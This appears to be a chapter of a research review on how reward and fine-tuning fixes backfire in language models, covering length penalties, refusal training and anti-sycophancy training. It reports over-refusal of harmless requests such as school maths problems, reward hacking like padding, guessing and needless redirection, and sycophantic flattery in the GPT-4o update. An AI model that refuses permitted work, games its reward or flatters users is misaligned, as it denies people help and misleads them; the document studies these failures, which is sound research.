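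Adly and colleagues then added a repetition penalty, based on the share of an answer's three-word sequences that are repeats. The answer loses points when this share passes a threshold. For example, "the patient has fever the patient has fever" contains six such sequences, of which four are distinct, so a third are repeats.

The repetition penalty doesn't remove the reward for length in wrong answers, so the model still has an incentive to pad them in ways the repetition count doesn't capture, such as restating a point in new words. The penalty can also apply to useful repetition, such as the full name of a drug that matters at several steps. Adly and colleagues don't report how often the model repeated itself before and after the change, so the penalty's effect is hard to judge.

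Around step 526, the model started to put asterisks around nearly every word and add meaningless phrases. This looks more like unstable training than a new exploit of the repetition count, because the repetition score got worse during this period. The model later recovered.

The cosine reward cut Llama3.1-8B's answers to 9 tokens in one project and made Gazal-R1's answers longer and repetitive in the other. Developers choose the reward values for short and long answers, and the two projects used different models and questions, so neither result shows what the cosine reward will do elsewhere.

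### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues propose a method called GR³ that multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

new reward = *R* / (1 + α*n*/*n̄*)

Here *R* is the original reward, *n* is the answer's length, *n̄* is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength. An answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. When *R* is either 0 or 1, brevity therefore counts only in correct answers. The formula also works with reward models, whose scores have no clear line between right and wrong.

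When Li and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, answers quickly became shorter and the task reward fell at every penalty strength they tried. They also tried penalising length only in chat answers whose reward was above a chosen threshold. Every threshold gave worse results than ordinary GRPO and made answers too short.

With GR³, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer went from 1,171 tokens to 1,178. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval score also rose, from 50.2 to 55.8, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on a judge's bias toward long answers. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% with GR³, using 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens with GRPO. On one set of programming problems, it scored slightly lower with GR³ than with GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used about a third fewer tokens.

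Two other projects found similar benefits from tying length to quality. The RecGPT-Mobile team's final version multiplied the quality score by a length factor and prevented clearly worse outputs from scoring higher than better ones. Quality reached 78.6% with a median of 14 reasoning tokens. The model that judged quality also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning the judge's preferences.

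Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to score how concise a solution is, and multiplied that score by the correctness reward. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5% accuracy and 597 tokens, compared with 39.3% and 745 tokens under GRPO. But accuracy fell slightly on the two largest mathematics tests, and much of the average gain came from five extra correct answers on a set of 40 problems. The policy could also learn to exploit the conciseness score, since it comes from a learned model.

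GR³ still needs a suitable penalty strength, α, because too high a value makes it behave like an ordinary length penalty. Li and colleagues run a short trial and choose the largest α for which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below its group's average reward. They settled on 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat, where an answer of average length loses about 0.13% of its reward. Even a reduction this small can matter when a group's answers are about equally good, because GRPO divides by the spread of their rewards.

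The factor also depends on the lengths of the other rollouts in the group. In the guessing example, suppose α is 0.33 and nearly every rollout reasons, so the average length is about 2,050 tokens. Reasoning then earns 0.60 on average and guessing earns 0.30. If more than about 84% of the rollouts are guesses, the average length falls below 380 tokens and guessing earns more than reasoning. GR³ can therefore keep a model that reasons from switching to guessing, but it may not correct one that already guesses most of the time.

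Another problem arises when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose four correct answers have 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. With α at 0.33, they earn 0.86, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.67, for an average of 0.76. Training would discourage the three answers that score below that average, including the two of average length. Li and colleagues discard such groups, so the method puts no pressure on length when all the model's answers are correct.

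Finally, rescaling works only if rewards aren't negative. Suppose a reward model gives a bad answer −2. With α at 0.33, the answer would earn −1.50 at average length and −1.20 at twice that length, so padding it would raise its score, which is the incentive rescaling is meant to remove. GR³ avoids this by first converting the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1.

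## Refusal training and the refusal of harmless requests

A penalty for harmful answers can teach a model to refuse, much as a penalty for long answers can teach it to guess. A model rewarded only for helpfulness learns to help with whatever people ask, including how to steal a car. Developers correct this with refusal training, in which they have the model imitate refusals of harmful requests or reward it for refusing them. The usual side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests.

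Anthropic's 2022 assistant, which learned from people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, was an early example of a model that tended to give evasive answers on sensitive subjects. Since 2023, researchers have been able to measure how often models refuse harmless requests with XSTest, a test set that includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### When refusing pays

Suppose that helping a harmless user earns *b* points, helping a harmful one costs *c* points, and refusing earns 0. If a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, helping earns on average

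(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

Refusing scores higher than answering when *p* exceeds *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 10%. A model that follows this rule refuses every request with a 15% chance of harm, although 85 out of 100 such requests are harmless.

More generally, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *H*), where *G* is the reward for answering a harmless request minus the reward for refusing it, and *H* is the reward for refusing a harmful request minus the reward for answering it. In the example, *G* is 1 and *H* is 9. Adding a 1-point reward for correct refusals raises *H* to 10 and lowers the threshold to 9%. Deducting 2 points for needless refusals instead raises *G* to 3 and the threshold to 25%.

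The threshold matters only when the model is unsure. A model that could always recognise a harmful request would never refuse a harmless one, whatever the values of *b* and *c*. Developers can therefore reduce over-refusal by changing the points or by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### An uneven reward for refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built an uneven reward to see what a model would learn from it. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse harmful ones. Their simplest reward gave these scores:

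| Request | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful | +3 | −3 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

For clearly labelled requests, *G* is 3 and *H* is 6, so refusing earns more reward on average than answering once the chance of harm exceeds one in three. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 234 of the 649 examples (36%) were harmful. A model that ignored both the picture and the question would therefore average a reward of +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything.

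The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word. If an answer has 100 words and a refusal has 10, the deduction lowers *G* to 2.1 and raises *H* to 6.9, which brings the threshold down to 23%.

On ambiguous requests, the model gains 1.5 points by refusing, even if it understands the picture perfectly. The reference responses to these requests contain an answer and a brief safety note, so the model is meant to answer. A reward for helpfulness alone would also favour answering. Refusing scores higher only because the reward includes points for refusal, so those points created the exploit.

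Yao and colleagues also tried a second and a third reward. The second awarded up to 3 points for using the words of a reference response, and it no longer favoured refusing ambiguous requests. The third also awarded points for naming things in the picture. A larger model then judged the trained models' outputs. The table shows the share it classed as reward hacking when training and testing left out ambiguous requests.

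| Model size (parameters) | Refuse-or-answer scores | With reference wording | With picture keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

These rates include generic and irrelevant answers as well as needless refusals, so they overstate how often the models refused harmless requests. Including ambiguous requests raised the 2-billion-parameter model's rate under the first reward from 42.6% to 48.1%.

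The second reward's refuse-or-answer scores have a threshold of 36%, only slightly higher than the first reward's. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the reference wording, since a refusal of a harmless request shares few words with a normal answer and so loses points.

The reward for picture keywords was meant to make models look more carefully, but hacking rose at every model size. A model could earn the reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question. On a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues used a judging model to check whether answers matched the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in the reward. That is plausible, but the different results could also be due to the different tasks.

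Larger models did better, but under the first reward, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave a worse answer than it had before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

### How refusals spread

Over-refusal can also arise without any reward for refusing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses, and a model trained on refusals of harmful requests can learn to refuse harmless ones too.

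*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the refusal of harmless requests to the harmless parts of harmful ones. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. A model that learns to refuse it may also come to associate refusal with "create a video" or even "Can you help me". The paper calls such cues refusal triggers.

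To test the idea, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. When the researchers rewrote the requests to be less similar to the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%.

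They then replaced the roughly 22,000 ordinary examples in the mixture with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, each with a helpful answer. They also tried both sets of examples with reinforcement learning, using a rule-based check for harmful responses. Their tests included the hard prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024), a large collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, ordinary examples | Fine-tuning, trigger examples | RL, ordinary examples | RL, trigger examples |
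|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

With ordinary examples, the fine-tuned model refused nearly all the maths problems, which were plainly harmless. The model trained with reinforcement learning didn't do this, but it still refused almost every hard OR-Bench prompt. The trigger examples reduced refusals of harmless requests in both cases, but refusal rates mostly stayed above those of the untrained model, and the models refused fewer harmful requests. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their figures give little indication of whether the other answers were useful.

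In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use changes in the model's parameters to explain why refusal spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. An update that makes refusal more likely on one prompt also makes it more likely on another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model's output on the two prompts depends on its parameters. They found high similarity between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. For example, a question about "terminating" people one dislikes resembles a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Ordinary fine-tuning left this similarity almost unchanged, so continued training on refusals kept raising the refusal rates for both kinds of prompts.

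One remedy is to add a stage before refusal training that teaches the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently in one of its middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of prompts that the model answered from 34% to 71% on OR-Bench and from 80% to 91% on PHTest. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Compliance on XSTest rose from 66% to 93%, but the model had been trained on those same prompts during the extra stage.

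Adding the XSTest prompts to ordinary fine-tuning raised OR-Bench compliance only to 53%. More data therefore only partly fixes this spillover, and how the model learns from the data also matters. The extra stage also had a drawback, since a judging model rated the resulting model's answers better than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model in only 45.8% of comparisons.

A simpler change is to remove the apology from safety examples, which often begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. After training on such examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained it on the reasons alone, it explained how to blow up a balloon but still declined to help blow up a house. Its compliance on XSTest rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at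 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training works badly when the same information has both good and bad uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, fully answered the one that read like a technical exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

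Yuan and colleagues, who developed safe completion at OpenAI, instead reward the model according to what its answer contains. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *s* is safety and *h* is helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An answer that follows OpenAI's written policy has an *s* of 1, a serious violation has an *s* of 0, and a minor one falls in between. The model can earn helpfulness by doing the task, or by explaining why it won't and offering safe alternatives. A bare refusal therefore scores low despite being safe, and a seriously unsafe answer scores 0 however useful it is.

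Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which had required a refusal if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits answers that would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe common car-theft methods in broad terms. It must still refuse if the user states a clear intent to do harm.

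To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe completion. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first released model trained with safe completion, but this isolates the reward's effect less well because the models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and models graded the answers.

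In the controlled pair, safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests, meaning those whose intent was unclear, and similarly safe answers to clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Graders also scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe completion raised this score by more than a point on malicious requests, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores at least 2. The score rose only slightly on dual-use requests and on harmless ones, which matter most for over-refusal.

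The remaining failures were less severe. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The controlled pair showed a similar shift. On the biology prompts, both models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. That model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

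Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly with similar results:

| Comparison | Method | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

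### What the new reward encourages

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores creates an incentive for minor safety violations. Suppose a safe alternative scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A full answer that scores 1 for helpfulness earns 0.8 if the grader considers it a minor violation and scores its safety at 0.8. A reward for refusing would have ranked the safe alternative higher, so developers who switch from that reward to the multiplied one create a new exploit.

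The reward can also encourage needless redirection. Suppose a request is harmless, but there is a probability *q* that the grader will mistake a full answer for a serious violation and give it 0. The full answer then scores 1 − *q* on average. Redirecting the user to an alternative that scores 0.6 is better rewarded once *q* exceeds 40%. If the grader gives the alternative 0.9, the threshold falls to 10%, the same as in the first example. The user would receive a checklist instead of the answer, and a count of refusals would not include this response.

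Yuan and colleagues don't report a search for either exploit. Later studies have found similar behaviour, but they don't trace it to this reward.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 finished models on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. General answers to dual-use requests were often still unsafe, because they could reveal a useful mechanism or weak point without giving instructions. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. These results fit the concern about answers that go slightly beyond what is acceptable.

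There was less evidence of needless redirection. When a model answered both the harmless and dual-use versions safely, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models came from several developers and were trained differently, so neither result isolates the effect of a safe-completion reward.

Grading such answers is also hard. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judging models and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance in borderline answers. Their scores differed mostly on partial disclaimers and indirect help, which a safe-completion reward has to score. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT stated a refusal and still gave operational guidance. An automatic grader might count that answer as safe.

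Other safety methods also produce answers that a refusal count would miss. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning made a model fully refuse 40% of hard OR-Bench prompts, while a new method reduced this to 30%. But partial refusals rose from 1% to 10%, so full compliance hardly changed, at 59% and 60%. Some partial refusals may still have been useful. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that refused 19.5% of harmless prompts and gave useful answers to 68.5%. The other 12% of its responses did not refuse but were not very helpful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more extreme change, in which some responses to harmful requests seemed to comply but contained no usable instructions.

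### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Another repair is meant to help the model resolve its uncertainty before it answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that reasoning in safety-trained models often just confirms a decision to refuse. They give the model one reward for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning and another for a safe final answer. They also train it on harmless requests, with a reward for helpfulness.

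They combined safety and compliance with harmless requests into a score on which 1 is perfect. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version trained without the reasoning reward. An earlier attempt added the rewards for the reasoning and the answer together and applied the total to the whole response. This caused harmful reasoning to spread to harmless requests, where it earned no reward, and the answers became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately limited this spillover.

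### Whether over-refusal is a choice

Developers might reasonably object that they accepted over-refusal deliberately. If helping a harmful user does nine times as much damage as helping a harmless one does good, then refusing at a 15% chance of harm is correct. Yuan and colleagues themselves call outright refusal an appropriate policy for early models such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. For biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) leaves open whether cautious filters prevent meaningful harm or mainly obstruct legitimate research.

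Some evidence suggests that it is hard to make models block more toxic prompts without also making them refuse more harmless ones. According to *BioTIER* (2026), OR-Bench found a strong correlation between the two across 32 models. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation between safety violations and over-refusal across 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. The results may differ because OR-Bench collects harmless requests that are hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

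Needless refusals are acceptable only if tolerating them prevents some harm, and refusing school maths problems prevents none. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered twice as many OR-Bench prompts while its safety score fell by one point, so most of the refusals that disappeared had added very little safety. Xue and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed a real trade-off, because reducing over-refusal raised the share of harmful requests let through from 1.4% to 8.0%.

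Setting a threshold also relies on the model's ability to estimate the chance of harm. Developers may deliberately set it at 10%, but if the model treats a question about balloons as though it were probably about explosives, it will refuse a question they meant it to answer.

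## Sycophancy fixes and resistance to valid correction

Developers have tried to make models less sycophantic by training them to keep correct answers when users object. Some of those models then also kept wrong answers when users offered good evidence that the answers were wrong. Refusal training can have a similar side effect, making a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones.

### Why preference rewards favour agreement

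A reward model trained on people's choices also learns any preference they have for agreement. Suppose a user's question assumes a common myth is true. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that goes along with the myth because it seems more supportive or because the rater believes the myth too. They expect the second effect to be strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, though they haven't tested this.

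To see how often rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

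Even a small gap in reward can matter when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing earns 0.1 points more than correcting. The optimal policy then agrees in 40% of its answers when β is 0.1 and in 65% when β is 0.05. If the reference model agrees in only 1% of its answers, the same gap raises agreement to just 2.7% when β is 0.1, so a model that rarely agrees with a false belief before training is fairly well protected.

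Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without producing such a gap, because the usual reward model works with log-odds. Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% choose it in the tenth. Agreeing answers get 54% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds of choosing them is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Sycophancy also comes from training that does not use preference rewards. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the first round of training to release. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept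 an answer they had already given when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Later training taught models to give in to such replies. In the Tülu-3 family, this tendency was strongest after the model had been trained to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

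Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

Two changes that look harmless separately can together make the reward favor flattery. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If one change moves 15% of the weight to user ratings, the frank answer still scores higher, 7.4 to 6.45. If a second change moves another 15%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, so a developer who tested them separately would approve both.

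OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. It released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

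This improvement undid a restraint on sycophancy, but it wasn't an attempt to fix sycophancy. The mechanism still resembles an exploit created by a fix, because the old reward had disfavoured flattery and an added term favoured it. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the effect of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up signal.

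### Training models to resist pressure

One possible fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, where agreeing earned 0.1 points too much, the penalty is 0.1, and agreement stays at 20%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce.

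The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so it doesn't discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. But developers must know which users are wrong and reliably detect when the model agrees with them. A user can imply a belief without stating it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The proposal is still theoretical, although earlier researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward when choosing among several answers.

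A more common approach is to train on examples of the model keeping a correct answer under pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) tested what else this training changes. The model first answers a question alone. If its answer is right, the user names a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" The yielding rate is the share of right answers the model then abandons. If its answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers it then corrects. The researchers also presented the same note as the user's own view.

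The experiments used four datasets and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before the new training, two Llama models yielded on average about 70% and 74% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 50%, and Qwen3-8B only 17%. Average updating rates were between 54% and 64%, but fell to between 40% and 56% when a note with the same content appeared as the user's view.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the anti-pressure pairs, the preferred answer kept a right answer when the user pushed back, and in the updating pairs it corrected a wrong one in response to a note. Joint training used both sets of pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. In each updating column, the first figure is for the neutral note and the second is for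 the note framed as the user's view.

| Dataset | Yielding after anti-pressure training | Updating after anti-pressure training | Yielding after joint training | Updating after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
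| AQuA (maths problems) | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training reduced valid updating more than it reduced yielding to pressure. On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the untrained model updated on 80% of neutral notes and 56% of notes framed as the user's. If the test questions were similar, the trained model updated on about a quarter of the neutral notes and fewer than one in ten of those framed as the user's. The training set contained only 336 anti-pressure pairs.

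The other rows are less discouraging. On PopQA, the same training reduced yielding even more and improved updating. On TruthfulQA, the only loss was 3 points, or about two questions. Joint training largely reversed the damage on EX-FEVER but increased yielding on AQuA.

Across all the models, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 at least one updating rate fell. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training and yielded more after it. Joint training produced a trade-off in seven of the 16 combinations, and in the other nine it reduced yielding and improved both kinds of updating. Since Ma and colleagues count any loss, however small, as a trade-off, the size of the changes is more informative than these counts.

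Conversely, training a model to update on evidence can make it yield more to pressure. Training Llama-3.1 only to update raised its updating rate on AQuA by 15.0 points with the neutral note, but also raised yielding by 11.7 points. On PopQA, the same training lowered yielding by 26.4 points, so the trade-off doesn't always occur.

### Whether yielding and updating share a mechanism

Ma and colleagues compared the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding to pressure with the 50 that contributed most to updating on evidence. The two sets shared between 38% and 90% of their neurons, depending on the model and dataset, whereas two random sets would share almost none. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

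That overlap might only mean that both behaviours involve reading a message about the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer stronger evidence, because they removed the parameters involved. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 parameters in each of two open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these sources would have corrected a mistake. Their general abilities hardly changed.

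The researchers then selected parameters again, this time using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the new selection matched the old one. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave a 70 to 85% match, so the two behaviours rely only partly on the same parameters.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested four commercial models on factual questions. In half the cases the model's first answer was right and it then received a wrong suggestion, and in the other half its first answer was wrong and it received the right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from trustworthy sources. Instructions that warned models only against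 deferring to the user made them less likely to adopt suggestions from either source.

A further experiment casts some doubt on the idea that models defer in order to please. The researchers told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models about as much in both cases. Models may therefore defer partly because they give too much weight to unsupported claims.

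Evidence also suggests that models can separate the two behaviours if they have room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points at the shorter limit, which is within the margin of error, and raised it by 5.7 points at the longer one.

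Lee trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would correct a wrong answer, then tested whether the same classifier could predict when it would abandon a right one. Adding the classifier's score to the model's confidence improved these predictions when replies were short, but not when they were long. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activity away from giving in, abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee ran the steering test without letting the model reason, so the drop in corrections might be smaller with full replies.

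Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, trained the reasoning directly. Their method, SMART, searches for different lines of reasoning and rewards each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. It also rewards a correct final answer. To check for over-correction, they took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure. The table shows how often the model accepted the suggestion.

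| Model | Prompt to reason step by step | Fine-tuning against sycophancy | GRPO | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 75.2% | 35.2% | 47.8% | 72.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning against sycophancy made models reject most of these valid corrections. Models trained with SMART accepted far more of them and also resisted false suggestions better. When the user's question contained an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 50.3% of the time after SMART and 21.6% after the fine-tuning. So models don't always have to become less open to valid corrections in order to resist false suggestions. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the unmodified models accepted valid corrections, so the exact loss from fine-tuning is unknown. Their users also gave no reasons for the corrections, so a model could do well by recognising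 the right answer when it was mentioned, without weighing evidence.

### Why counting changed answers rewards stubbornness

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model abandons a right answer, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and then face a challenge on all 100 answers.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after the challenge |
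|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Reconsiders | 6 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74 |
| Gives in easily | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |

The model that reconsiders is the most accurate by 14 points, but a test that counts only abandoned answers ranks it below the stubborn model. Counting every changed answer is even less fair, because the model that reconsiders changed 26 answers and the stubborn model changed none.

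Lee's rule is that a challenge raises a model's accuracy when its initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. That threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, for the model that reconsiders. It is 50% for the model that gives in easily, which started at 60%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy. A model with higher initial accuracy must be more selective about which answers it changes for a challenge to help.

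A low rate of changed answers can also come from overconfidence. Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's chosen answer led the suggested one, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed. A suggestion that removes 2 points overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5, even though the model gives it the same weight. Later training made these leads between two and twenty times as large. It also made answers, including wrong ones, harder to change in a single prompt.

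In conversation, being confident in a correct answer often did little to stop a model from abandoning it. When the user replied with a different answer, every OLMo-2 version that Yao and colleagues could test abandoned all the correct answers it was most confident in, while Qwen2.5-Instruct abandoned about a quarter. They call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a confident answer less readily than a doubtful one.

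Some evaluations of sycophancy fixes don't test whether the model still accepts valid corrections. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and trains a model to respond as it would without the suggestion. It measures how often the model picks the user's answer and how accurately it answers ordinary questions. A model that learned to ignore all user suggestions, including correct ones, could score well on both measures.

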